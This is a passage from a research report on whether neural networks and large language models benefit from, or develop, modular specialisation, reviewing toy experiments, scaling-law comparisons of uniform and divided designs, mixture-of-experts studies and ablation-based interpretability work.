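In their 2021 study, Béna and Goodman used two modules of 100 neurons, each reading one digit, and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output stage of five neurons to see which digit each module could identify. They tested how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied. They also searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised each digit, and counted how many lay in each module. The retraining and similarity measures began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the modules in each direction remain. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but only slightly until about $Q = 0.4$.

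The version published in 2025 cut the modules to 25 neurons in the main test, so that the network had little spare capacity, and replaced the search for weights with ablation. Specialisation was still weak even above $Q = 0.4$. Accuracy improved as the modules gained connections with each other, at least partly because the network then had more weights to train. Better performance on this task did not require more specialised modules.

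Béna and Goodman also found that the modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because each digit already provided information about the other. When the inputs were letters and each module's letters came from a different set, the modules specialised more. Limiting the number of neurons also had a strong effect. If both modules received both digits, they divided the work only when a module was too small to recognise both by itself. Larger modules could each do the whole task, so training did not favour dividing it.

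Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. In networks with many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules started to process it, and the module meant for the later digit switched to that digit once it arrived. Ablating that module would therefore have different effects at different times, which seriously complicates lesion studies because they usually treat a part's function as fixed.

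Specialisation can also appear in networks without built-in modules. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that groups of neurons specialised for complex behaviour, such as responding differently in different contexts, without any anatomical constraints. This happened only when the input varied along a small number of dimensions. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exact conditions under which each neuron in an energy-efficient network should represent a single variable. These conditions depend on the range of values that occur in the data and don't require the variables to be statistically independent. This qualifies Béna and Goodman's result with repeated digits, since a correlation between two inputs may not be enough by itself to prevent specialisation.

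A task that divides into independent parts doesn't guarantee specialised neurons. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), a network had to hold two independent items in memory. Its neurons responded to mixtures of the two unless training penalised information shared between two groups of neurons.

### What the right division is worth

A division that matches the problem can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner needs ten examples to work out how an outcome depends on one quantity. If the outcome depends on five quantities in some arbitrary way, covering every combination takes $10^5$, or 100,000, examples. If the learner knows that the outcome is the sum of five separate effects, about fifty may be enough.

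Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a theory in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. In their model, the number of examples that an undivided network needs grows roughly exponentially with $m$, the number of input dimensions. A modular network adds up the outputs of several modules, each of which receives only a summary of the input with a small number of dimensions, $b$. If the task has the same form, the number of examples this network needs depends on $b$ and not on $m$, provided the training data outnumber the network's parameters. With more parameters than data, the error still rises with $m$, but only linearly.

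Modules alone did not bring this benefit. When Boopathy and colleagues trained a modular network in the usual way on functions made of sine waves, it needed more data than an undivided network. They therefore added a step before training to find the summary for each module that lets the modules fit the data with the smallest weights, because the wrong summaries should require larger ones. With this step, the modular network beat both of the others. It also did best at naming the objects in several small photographs at once, including combinations of objects that were absent from its training data.

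On a variant of the sine-wave task where the modules depend on the input in a more complicated way, even ordinary modular training beat the undivided network, with an error of 0.56 against 1.30. The extra step reduced the error to 0.39. The experimenters still supplied much of the solution by choosing the number of modules, deciding that the outputs should add up, and adapting the search to the form of each task. In practice the data needed also kept growing with $m$, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

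### Why training often misses it

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether networks learn by themselves to divide a task well among modules. In the simplest of their tasks, each example contains two numbers and a label identifying one of several rules. Each rule multiplies the numbers by its own pair of constants and adds the results. The ideal network would use one module for each rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks like this, with between 2 and 32 rules, using simple feed-forward networks, attention and recurrent networks.

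The experimenters compared four designs. The first was an undivided network. The second was a standard modular network, in which each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determined how much each answer counted. The third was a modular network that weighted the answers using only the label, so that the two numbers couldn't interfere with the weighting. In the fourth, the experimenters assigned each rule to its own module.

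The network with assigned modules usually did best, especially with many rules, and learned faster. The standard modular network generally beat the undivided one, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided network did about as well or sometimes better. Given enough capacity, an undivided network can compute anything that the network with assigned modules can, so its disadvantage comes from which solutions training finds.

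The modular networks had two faults. Some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules, which Mittal and colleagues call collapse. If there are $R$ equally common rules, $R$ modules, and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that goes to module $m$, one of their measures is

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

which is 0 when all the modules do equal work and 1 when at least one does none. Many modules also contributed to several rules instead of specialising in one. Both faults became worse as the number of rules increased, and basing the choice only on the label helped just a little. A likely reason is that a module with a small early advantage gets more of the examples, and so more training, which increases its advantage.

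Designers can correct collapse by adding a penalty for uneven use, as they often do in a mixture of experts. But in these tests, a network that chose its modules at random didn't collapse and still specialised poorly, so equal use alone doesn't produce a division of labour. A designer who follows Salatiello's advice therefore can't rely on ordinary training to find the right modules.

### From toy tasks to large models

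The retina networks had at most 129 adjustable numbers, and Kimi K3 has about 20 billion times as many. But size may matter less than how experimenters designed the tasks. In every task where a correct division clearly helped, experimenters had built that division into the task. Mittal and colleagues also gave each network exactly as many modules as there were rules. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts of language or planning, and those parts may overlap too much for separate modules to help.

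It is also unclear whether large models count as short of resources. They have enormous numbers of neurons, which should weaken the pressure to specialise, according to Béna and Goodman's results. But they also have far more to learn than two digits, and specialisation seems to depend on whether one part could do the whole job alone. Only measurements inside large models can settle the question.

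Mittal and colleagues gave every network an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so their experiments could not test whether modular networks need less data, as Boopathy and colleagues predict. They also didn't tune the training settings for each model, which may have put the modular networks at a disadvantage if they are harder to train.

The negative results carry over better than the numbers do, because one counterexample refutes a general rule. The threshold of $Q = 0.49$, for example, comes from a task in which each module needed only one bit from the other, and Béna and Goodman suggest that this may be why specialisation appeared only when the connections were so sparse.

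## Controlled comparisons of uniform and divided AI models

Calling a uniform design easier to scale can mean that it makes fewer errors for the same amount of computing, runs faster on existing chips, or takes engineers less time to design its parts and the connections between them. A design can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For instance, a mixture of experts usually makes fewer errors than a plain transformer for the same compute, but it is harder to run. Researchers have measured errors most thoroughly, because they can train two designs on the same data and compare the results.

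### Error for the same compute

Developers can rarely afford to train two versions of a very large model to find out which is better. They train many small ones, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use the standard formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on data it has not seen, measured as the average of the penalty $-\log p$ described earlier. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how much error comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly those two errors shrink as $N$ and $D$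 grow.

Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. If a developer divides this budget between size and data in the best proportion, the formula implies that the excess error falls as

$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For one of their designs, Shukor and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.301 and $\beta$ at 0.335, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.16. Ten times the compute would then cut the excess error by about 31 per cent.

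An invented example shows why the exponent matters so much. Suppose that a uniform model has an excess error of $C^{-0.10}$ and a specialised model has one of $0.7\,C^{-0.07}$, with $C$ in arbitrary units. At one unit of compute, the specialised model's excess error is 30 per cent lower. The two are equal when

$$C^{-0.10} = 0.7\,C^{-0.07}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{1/0.03} \approx 146{,}000$$

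So the specialised model does better until compute reaches about 150,000 units, and does worse after that. At a billion units its excess error is 30 per cent higher than the uniform model's. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 units would have picked the wrong design for a large model. The crossing point is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the specialised model's exponent were 0.08 instead of 0.07, the crossing point would move to about 56 million units.

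*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) was an early study that compared many designs in this way. The team trained more than 100 language models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although some other design often did better at a given size. An automated search had produced one of the other designs, the Evolved Transformer, by combining attention with another type of layer. Its error was slightly lower than the plain transformer's at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) and higher at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), where it used about 12 per cent more compute but had fewer parameters.

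Two of the ten designs were even more uniform than a plain transformer, because their layers shared weights as well as structure. Both were hard to scale. The score of one, ALBERT, on a set of language tests fell from 73.7 to 62.9 as the model grew. The version that Tay and colleagues tested also shared weights between the half of the network that processes the input and the half that produces the output, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the results suggest that repeating a structure works best when each copy can learn its own weights.

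These models are small and old by current standards. Tay and colleagues also gave every design the same number of training steps rather than the same compute, so their ranking is only a rough guide.

### One network or a separate visual system

Vision is the best test of a real division, because many AI models have a separate part for it. In late fusion, a vision encoder, such as the one in Kimi K3, converts a picture into lists of numbers and passes them to the language model. In early fusion, a single transformer processes image patches and words together from its first layer, and the only part specific to images is one small set of weights that puts the patches into the right format.

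Shukor and colleagues compared designs by training 457 models, each with between 0.3 billion and 4 billion parameters active on each token. The early-fusion and late-fusion models all started from random weights and learned from the same mixture of captioned pictures, illustrated web pages and plain text. The two designs performed almost equally well for the same compute. Early fusion was slightly ahead among small models, and the gap closed as the models grew. Total error, including $E$, fell as $C^{-0.0492}$ with early fusion and $C^{-0.0494}$ with late fusion.

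With the same training compute, the two designs reached the same error, but the best late-fusion model had more parameters and the best early-fusion model trained on more tokens. Early fusion would therefore take less compute to run once trained. After further training to answer questions about pictures, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 per cent with early fusion and 46.8 per cent with late fusion, a difference too small to mean much.

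The same team also tried dividing a single network between images and text. In one version, a learned router chose among eight experts. In another, the designers sent every image token to an image expert and every text token to a text expert. The learned router gave clearly lower error, so the division that seems obvious to a person was apparently not the best one for the network. Assigned modules had usually done best in the toy experiments by Mittal and colleagues, but there the experimenters knew the true rules. The comparison between the image and text versions may be uneven, though, because the fixed version seems to have had only one expert for each kind of token, and so fewer stored parameters.

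However, developers usually start with an encoder that has already learned from a huge collection of pictures, rather than one with random weights. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, tested whether that head start lasts. They trained language models of 11 sizes, with and without an encoder of about 400 million parameters. Both versions learned from the same mixture of data and used the same number of tokens for each picture.

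The versions did equally well on plain text, as one would expect, but the encoder helped on text about pictures. At the largest amount of compute tested, $10^{21}$ operations, a model without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same error as a model with one. However, the excess error of the model without an encoder fell faster as compute $C$ increased, as $C^{-0.378}$ compared with $C^{-0.300}$. Chen and colleagues extend the two curves and predict that the curves will cross at about $6.1\times10^{21}$ operations, with an 80 per cent interval from $4.2\times10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$. They estimate that training Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3, took about $10^{25}$ operations.

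This prediction is for six times the largest amount of compute they tested. When they fitted the method to smaller amounts, it predicted the error at 2.5 times the compute to within about 2 per cent. That is encouraging, but the prediction assumes that both designs have the same $E$ and that the encoder stays the same size. A larger encoder might keep its lead in a larger model. Their main calculation counts only the language model's compute. Including the encoder's compute brings the two exponents much closer, to 0.378 and 0.362, but it also raises the compute counted for the models with encoders, so the crossing would come no later.

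The encoder's advantage also varies by task. It had nearly disappeared for science and mathematics problems, where the pictures are mostly symbols and simple diagrams. For describing photographs or reading text inside an image, the model without an encoder is predicted to catch up much later. A designer might therefore drop the encoder much sooner from a model that mostly reasons about diagrams than from one that has to describe photographs or read text.

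In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, a separate encoder with no earlier training gave no lasting advantage, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiments a trained encoder gave an advantage that shrank. This is probably because the earlier training helps, rather than having a separate encoder, though the two teams used different data and designs. In the models without an encoder, the early layers did much of the visual processing that an encoder would have done.

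*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, November 2026) presents a scaling law for division in time. All its models have a trained encoder, but some language models receive pictures from the start and others only after a long period of training on text alone. The paper calls these schedules early and late fusion too, but here the terms refer to timing. In the main experiment, every model trained on 56 billion tokens in total.

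Leaving pictures until late gave lower error on captions. The advantage was 0.159 in models with 300 million parameters and 0.095 in models with a billion, a fall of 40 per cent. Under the fitted law, the advantage is proportional to $N^{-0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, which would give a fall of about 45 per cent. The harm to language was much larger. With no plain text in the final phase, the billion-parameter model's error on text rose from 3.03 to 5.85. When text made up about a fifth of that phase, the error on text was only 3.16, but the model lost about a third of the gain on captions. The harm to language barely changed as the models grew, and lower error on captions did not reliably improve scores on vision tests. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend mixing text and pictures from the start. All their models keep the encoder, so their results give no reason to remove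 it.

### Whether one transformer suits every task

A uniform design could scale well on average and still suit some tasks badly. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for designs that suit particular tasks better. A transformer puts its numbers through fixed curves between its matrix multiplications. The usual curve in the feed-forward networks leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Teney and colleagues replaced such curves with adjustable ones and let training shape them for a single task, using data held back from the rest of the training. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch on the same task and on others.

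On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned designs did much better than a standard transformer, learning to add four-digit numbers or solve nested arithmetic problems two to three times as fast. On some tasks they also removed the large differences between training runs that started from different random weights. But the gains rarely carried over between tasks, except closely related ones such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard one on tasks they were not tuned for.

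On children's stories, by contrast, the tuned designs usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gains on computer code were somewhat larger, and designs tuned for English and for code worked about equally well on either. This fits Goldblum and colleagues' suggestion that one general preference can suit many subjects, at least for the kinds of data that language models mostly learn from, but the arithmetic results suggest that it doesn't hold for every subject.

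Teney and colleagues warn that their experiments are tiny compared with current language models and that the differences may vanish with more data. Earlier studies have found that the choice of architecture can matter less at larger scales. The experiments also don't show that a network needs a separate part for arithmetic. Testing that would require giving different curves to different parts of one network and comparing it with a uniform network on a mixture of tasks. Teney and colleagues instead suggest tuning one set of curves for several tasks at once, which would keep the network uniform.

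### Many identical experts

A mixture of experts is divided but still uniform, because its experts all have the same structure. Before training, they differ only in their random starting weights. Even in a trained model, swapping two experts, along with the matching rows of $W_r$ and entries of $b_r$ in the router, would not change the model's answers. The cerebellum and the hypothalamus could not be swapped this way because their structures differ.

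To find out which features of mixture-of-experts models matter, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 language models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They varied the number and size of the experts while keeping the number of active parameters per token fixed. Adding experts improved the models throughout the range tested, even when only 1/128 of the expert parameters were used for each token. Most mixtures also beat a plain transformer, except when the models were very small and trained on little data.

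The division itself did not seem to help. Li and colleagues cut the feed-forward network in a plain transformer into two, four or eight pieces and kept every piece active, so that the number of parameters stayed the same. The model did worse as the number of pieces increased. A mixture of experts thus benefits from having more parameters than it uses at once, which dividing the network makes possible, though the division itself harms performance. The benefit may also shrink with scale, since in Shukor and colleagues' models the advantage of mixtures over plain networks narrowed as the networks grew.

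Li and colleagues also tested layers with two pools of experts, where experts in one pool were twice the size of those in the other and each pool had half the parameters. The error was between those of the two most similar models with equal-sized experts, so varying the size brought no gain. Adding a "generalist" expert that processes every token made no difference or slightly raised the error, although another group has argued that such experts are essential.

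Two other projects did find a benefit from unequal experts. *HDEE* (2025) combined small language models, each trained on a different subject. Ensembles with unequal model sizes or unequal amounts of training had the lowest error in 20 of 21 subject areas. Chance alone would produce about 14, because two of the three arrangements tested were unequal. *FlexMoRE* (2026) compressed experts by different amounts. In its best model, the mathematics expert shrank by 31 per cent and the news expert by 99.96 per cent. The unequal models outperformed equal ones on average. However, the developers used benchmark scores to decide how far to compress each expert, which may have given the unequal models an advantage in the benchmark comparison.

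In both projects, people decided in advance which subject each expert would cover, so they could give harder subjects more capacity. In Li and colleagues' models, the router had to learn which tokens to send to a large expert, which may explain why unequal sizes didn't help there.

### Four brain-inspired experts

Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, or MiCRo (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025), is a language model with four experts in every layer, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. The language expert corresponds to areas that respond to words but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. The logic expert corresponds to the multiple-demand network, and the social expert to areas that people use to work out what others believe or intend. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine events. All four networks consist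 mainly of cortex, so MiCRo doesn't test whether a machine needs anything like a hypothalamus or brainstem.

The team built MiCRo from two trained language models, Llama and OLMo, each with about a billion parameters, by making four copies of every layer. Unlike most mixtures of experts, MiCRo copies the attention as well as the feed-forward network. A router then sends each token to one of the four copies. Each expert starts as a copy of a layer already trained on language, so the specialised model depends on an earlier uniform one.

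The team trained the model in three stages. First, it collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems, had another AI model, GPT-4o, assign each sentence to one of the four experts, and trained each expert on the sentences assigned to it. Next, it froze the experts and trained only the router. Finally, it trained the whole model on 939,000 instructions and answers, with the router sending each token to an expert. The experts largely kept their specialities during this much longer stage.

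AlKhamissi and colleagues used two controls. One was the original model without experts, trained on the same data. The other had four experts and the same three stages, but the team assigned sentences to experts at random. The table gives average scores on six tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Average score, per cent | OLMo | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Four experts, random sentences | 37.6 | 33.6 |
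| Four brain-inspired experts | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| The same, without the least relevant expert | 39.2 | 37.4 |

The control with random sentences is more informative because it has the same parameters, data and compute as MiCRo. MiCRo beat it by 1.1 points with OLMo and 2.7 with Llama, so the meaningful division seemed to help. MiCRo's lead over the model without experts was only 1.0 points with OLMo and 0.5 with Llama, even though MiCRo stores about four times as many parameters in its layers. That lead also varied by test. With Llama, MiCRo scored higher on questions about what story characters believe (59.2 against 55.8) but lower on school mathematics problems (34.7 against 35.7). When the team used medical material in the final stage instead, MiCRo's average lead was 0.3 points with either model.

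Neither control tests a different sensible division, such as one expert each for science, history, law and code. The experiment therefore supports giving experts meaningful specialities, but it doesn't show whether the brain's categories are better than others. The highest scores in the table also call for some caution, because the researchers used their own judgement of what each test required to choose which expert to disable. The model without experts had no such help.

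The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, presented at the ICLR conference, includes models with 3 billion parameters as well as 1 billion. It claims, more modestly than before, that MiCRo matches or outperforms similar models. Disabling individual experts showed that they have different functions. Without the logic expert, scores on mathematics fell greatly, while without the social expert they rose slightly. On two broader sets of tests, some topics depended on one expert and others on several. Disabling the language expert lowered scores on every kind of test. This makes sense for a model that works entirely through text, but people with severe damage to their language areas can often still reason.

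### What the comparisons hold equal

A fair comparison would match parameters, data and compute, but changing a model's design often makes this impossible. For example, adding an encoder adds parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model leaves many of its parameters unused on each token.

| Study | Designs compared | Parameters | Training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | Ten architectures | Different | Same text and number of steps | Different |
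| Shukor and colleagues | One network or a new encoder | Different | Same mixture, different amounts | Same |
| Chen and colleagues | No encoder or a trained one | Same language models, plus the encoder | Same mixture, apart from the encoder's earlier training | Same for the language model only |
| Liew and colleagues | Pictures early or late | Same | Same total | Nearly the same |
| Teney and colleagues | Standard or tuned curves | Same, apart from the curves | Same | Same number of steps |
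| Li and colleagues | Equal or unequal experts | Same, both active and total | Same | Same |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | No experts or brain-inspired ones | Similar active, about four times the total | Same | Similar |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Random or brain-inspired experts | Same | Same | Same |

Only Li and colleagues compared identical parts with structurally different ones while matching all three, and they found no benefit from the difference. However, their experts differed only in size, whereas parts of a brain also differ in how they are wired and how they learn. None of these studies tested those differences.

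### The hardware lottery

Two models can use the same number of operations and still take different amounts of time. The processors that train AI models are fastest when they multiply large, regularly shaped tables of numbers. A stack of identical layers suits these processors, and an engineer who speeds up one layer speeds up all of them. In a network with many unequal parts, some processors may finish early and wait for the others.

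The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of advantage the hardware lottery. She argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, benefited from graphics processors designed for video games. The hardware lottery may also partly explain Sutton's bitter lesson, since only methods that ran well on the available chips could gain the most from growing computing power.

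The comparison by Tay and colleagues included the Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts. At the second-largest size, the plain transformer carried out about 30 per cent more computation per second on the same chips. But the Switch Transformer needed a third less computation for each pass, so it completed more training steps per second despite using the hardware less efficiently, and it ended with lower error. Shukor and colleagues found that the more uniform design, early fusion, was better in practice as well as in theory. With the same compute budget on 16 processors, it trained faster than late fusion and used less memory.

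Software can also change which designs perform best. Tokens don't spread evenly among experts, so engineers commonly reserved room in each expert for twice the average load. At least half of that room went unused, and when too many tokens reached one expert, the extra ones could skip it. Newer software processes every token without reserving fixed amounts of space, and it gave a small but consistent improvement in Li and colleagues' tests. Uniform designs do have an advantage on present chips, which matters to anyone training a model now, but it's poor evidence about which designs would be best on different machines.

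### Design work

None of these studies counted the hours engineers spent on each design, but the number of choices a design adds gives a rough substitute. Shukor and colleagues point out that when a model combines an encoder and a language model, each part has its own settings, mixture of training data and response to more compute. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping their encoder at one size. If they had enlarged it along with the language model, they would have needed another set of experiments to find the best balance between the two.

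Unequal experts add even more choices, and the number of combinations grows so quickly that Li and colleagues limited their tests to two pools per layer. MiCRo needed examples from 19 existing datasets, labels from another AI model and a three-stage training procedure. A plain transformer needs none of this, though it benefits from years of other people's work on its settings and software.

In their 2,000 runs, Li and colleagues found that most settings other than the number and size of the experts had small effects within a reasonable range, so they advise developers to concentrate on those two. Automated searches can also do some of the design work, but they need to test candidates at several sizes, as the Evolved Transformer showed.

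## Inside trained language models: whether a uniform design divides itself

If the neurons of a plain transformer end up with different jobs, training must have divided the work. Researchers test for this with ablation, because measuring a model's error can't show it. They find the parts that matter for one task, disrupt them, and see which other tasks get worse. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they disrupt different kinds of parts and different amounts of the network.

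### From a pair of prompts to a ranking of neurons

The neurons in most of these studies are the hidden units of the feed-forward networks. The largest model that Han and colleagues studied has about 2.5 million of them, too many to disable one by one on thousands of prompts, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing each neuron without actually changing it.

The method needs two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers run the model on both prompts and record how active each neuron is just before the answer. They also calculate $m$, the model's preference for "are" over "is", and its gradient, which is how much $m$ would change if a neuron became slightly more active. The score of neuron $i$ is

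$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where the two $z$ terms are the neuron's activity on each prompt. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and that each extra unit of activity raises $m$ by 0.2. Its score is then $(3-1)\times 0.2 = 0.4$, so replacing its activity with the "key" value should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.4. A neuron scores near zero if it distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the verb, or if it affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts. The researchers add up the scores for all the pairs in a task and rank the neurons.

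For each pair, this takes two ordinary runs of the model and one calculation of the gradients, however many neurons there are. But it assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which is only roughly true. Han and colleagues therefore made the actual changes for the highest-scoring neurons.

### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains, and each domain depends on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing the right form of a verb. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and none was a mixture of experts.

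For each task, the team took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. They then measured the overlap between each pair of tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. This means that tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23 per cent of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6 per cent. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

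The team then replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task with the activity that belongs to the wrong answer, and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Points lost on other tasks in that domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
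|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19.

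These losses are larger than an ordinary lesion would cause, because the replacement activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to their average activity, which removes information without adding misleading information. The loss within formal reasoning was then 8.0 points instead of 32.9, and within physical reasoning 1.8 instead of 14.9. Other domains lost about 0.6 points, so the losses were still larger within the neurons' own domain, but the model performs fairly well without these neurons.

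Han and colleagues call this a modular architecture. In this report's terms it is functional specialisation, because they did not measure whether the neurons for a domain connect mainly to one another. The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, so a diagram of the model would not show a language area beside a reasoning area. Language also has many neurons in the early layers.

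Their explanation for the division is interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of people's motives at the same time. If the same neurons did all of this, the signals could get mixed up, and a correction that improved one ability could damage another. Brains might also divide their work to save energy, since they use less when fewer neurons are active. But nothing in a transformer's training penalises active neurons, so energy saving isn't needed to explain the division in the models. Interference is plausible, but the study didn't measure or vary it.

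### Shared words and shared answers

Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, so a model might separate them by subject without separating the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups using only the similarity of their prompts. They scored how well the groups matched the intended domains, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain still had more neurons in common after the team controlled for similarity in meaning, though the effect was smallest when the control compared whole sentences.

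They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a language problem right 77 per cent of the time, but both versions of a reasoning problem right less than 10 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons showed a split between language and everything else, but no clear split among the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 has some ability with words for objects and feelings, so that ability alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the finer divisions.

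This control matters because methods for explaining networks can find patterns in almost anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard statistics showed an apparent response to photographs of people.

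The layout of the tasks remains a weakness. Seven of the nine physical tasks present two worked examples and then a question with a one-word answer, so some of the neurons they share may handle that format. The controls also compared the prompts but not the answers. This matters because the team recorded activity just before the answer, where neurons that prepare a number or a particular kind of word could matter a lot.

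Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, addressed this problem more directly for arithmetic. They gave five smaller models the same sum in figures and in words, and found that the models used similar connections for both. The models used different connections when asked to write out "2 * 1 + 3" in words instead of calculating it. They also handled finding the structure of a short sentence largely separately from finding which part of a sum to calculate first, although the two tasks are formally similar. For arithmetic at least, the division depends more on the task than on the symbols the model reads or writes.

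### Whether grammar has a region of its own

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared the circuits for different tasks in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task even when everything outside it carries misleading activity. Five of the tasks tested the form of language, such as the plural of an invented word. The others used language for something else, such as naming a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple.

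They found no grammar region when they measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlapped. The median overlap was 15 per cent for two tasks on the form of language, and 11 per cent when one of those tasks was paired with a task of the other kind. Every circuit also included all the feed-forward blocks, from the first layer to the last.

They then tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another. If $m$ is the whole model's score on the new task, $m_0$ its score when all the activity is misleading, and $m_C$ its score when only the borrowed circuit works properly, the circuit recovers

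$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

of the performance. The median was 11 per cent between tasks on form and 14 per cent between tasks of the other kind, but only 1 to 5 per cent across the two groups. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated form from the rest, and the separation became clearer when the team studied individual neurons. Even so, 11 per cent is a poor score. Circuits for grammar seem to resemble one another without forming a single unit that does all the grammar.

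This helps explain the results from Han and colleagues. A feed-forward block contains tens of thousands of neurons, so tasks can all use the same block while relying on different neurons inside it.

In 2025 AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues reported a language network in AI models, using a method borrowed from brain scanning. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then set them to zero, which damaged performance. Hanna and colleagues object that a few neurons in these models are up to 20 times more active than others in their layer. A search for large differences would tend to pick these out, and setting them to zero could damage any ability. Attribution patching is less vulnerable to this objection because a very active neuron gets a high score only if it also affects the answer. AlKhamissi and Tuckute's method also gave mixed results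 for reasoning, according to Han and colleagues.

### Six families of experts

A mixture of experts seems the most likely kind of model to divide its work visibly, because its parts are already separate. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them on each token, plus one that processes every token.

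The team recorded which experts the router favoured for different kinds of text, then chose six families of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They made these choices before disabling anything so that they couldn't adjust the families to suit the results. To disable a family, they stopped the router from sending tokens to its experts, so the tokens went to other experts.

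A family had to pass two tests to count as a module. Losing any 16 of 128 experts does some damage, so the first test compared the family with about ten random sets of the same size. The harm to the family's own subject had to exceed the average harm from the random sets by more than two standard deviations. The second test, for selectivity, compared languages only with languages and abilities only with abilities. Losing the family could harm any other subject at most one third as much as its own.

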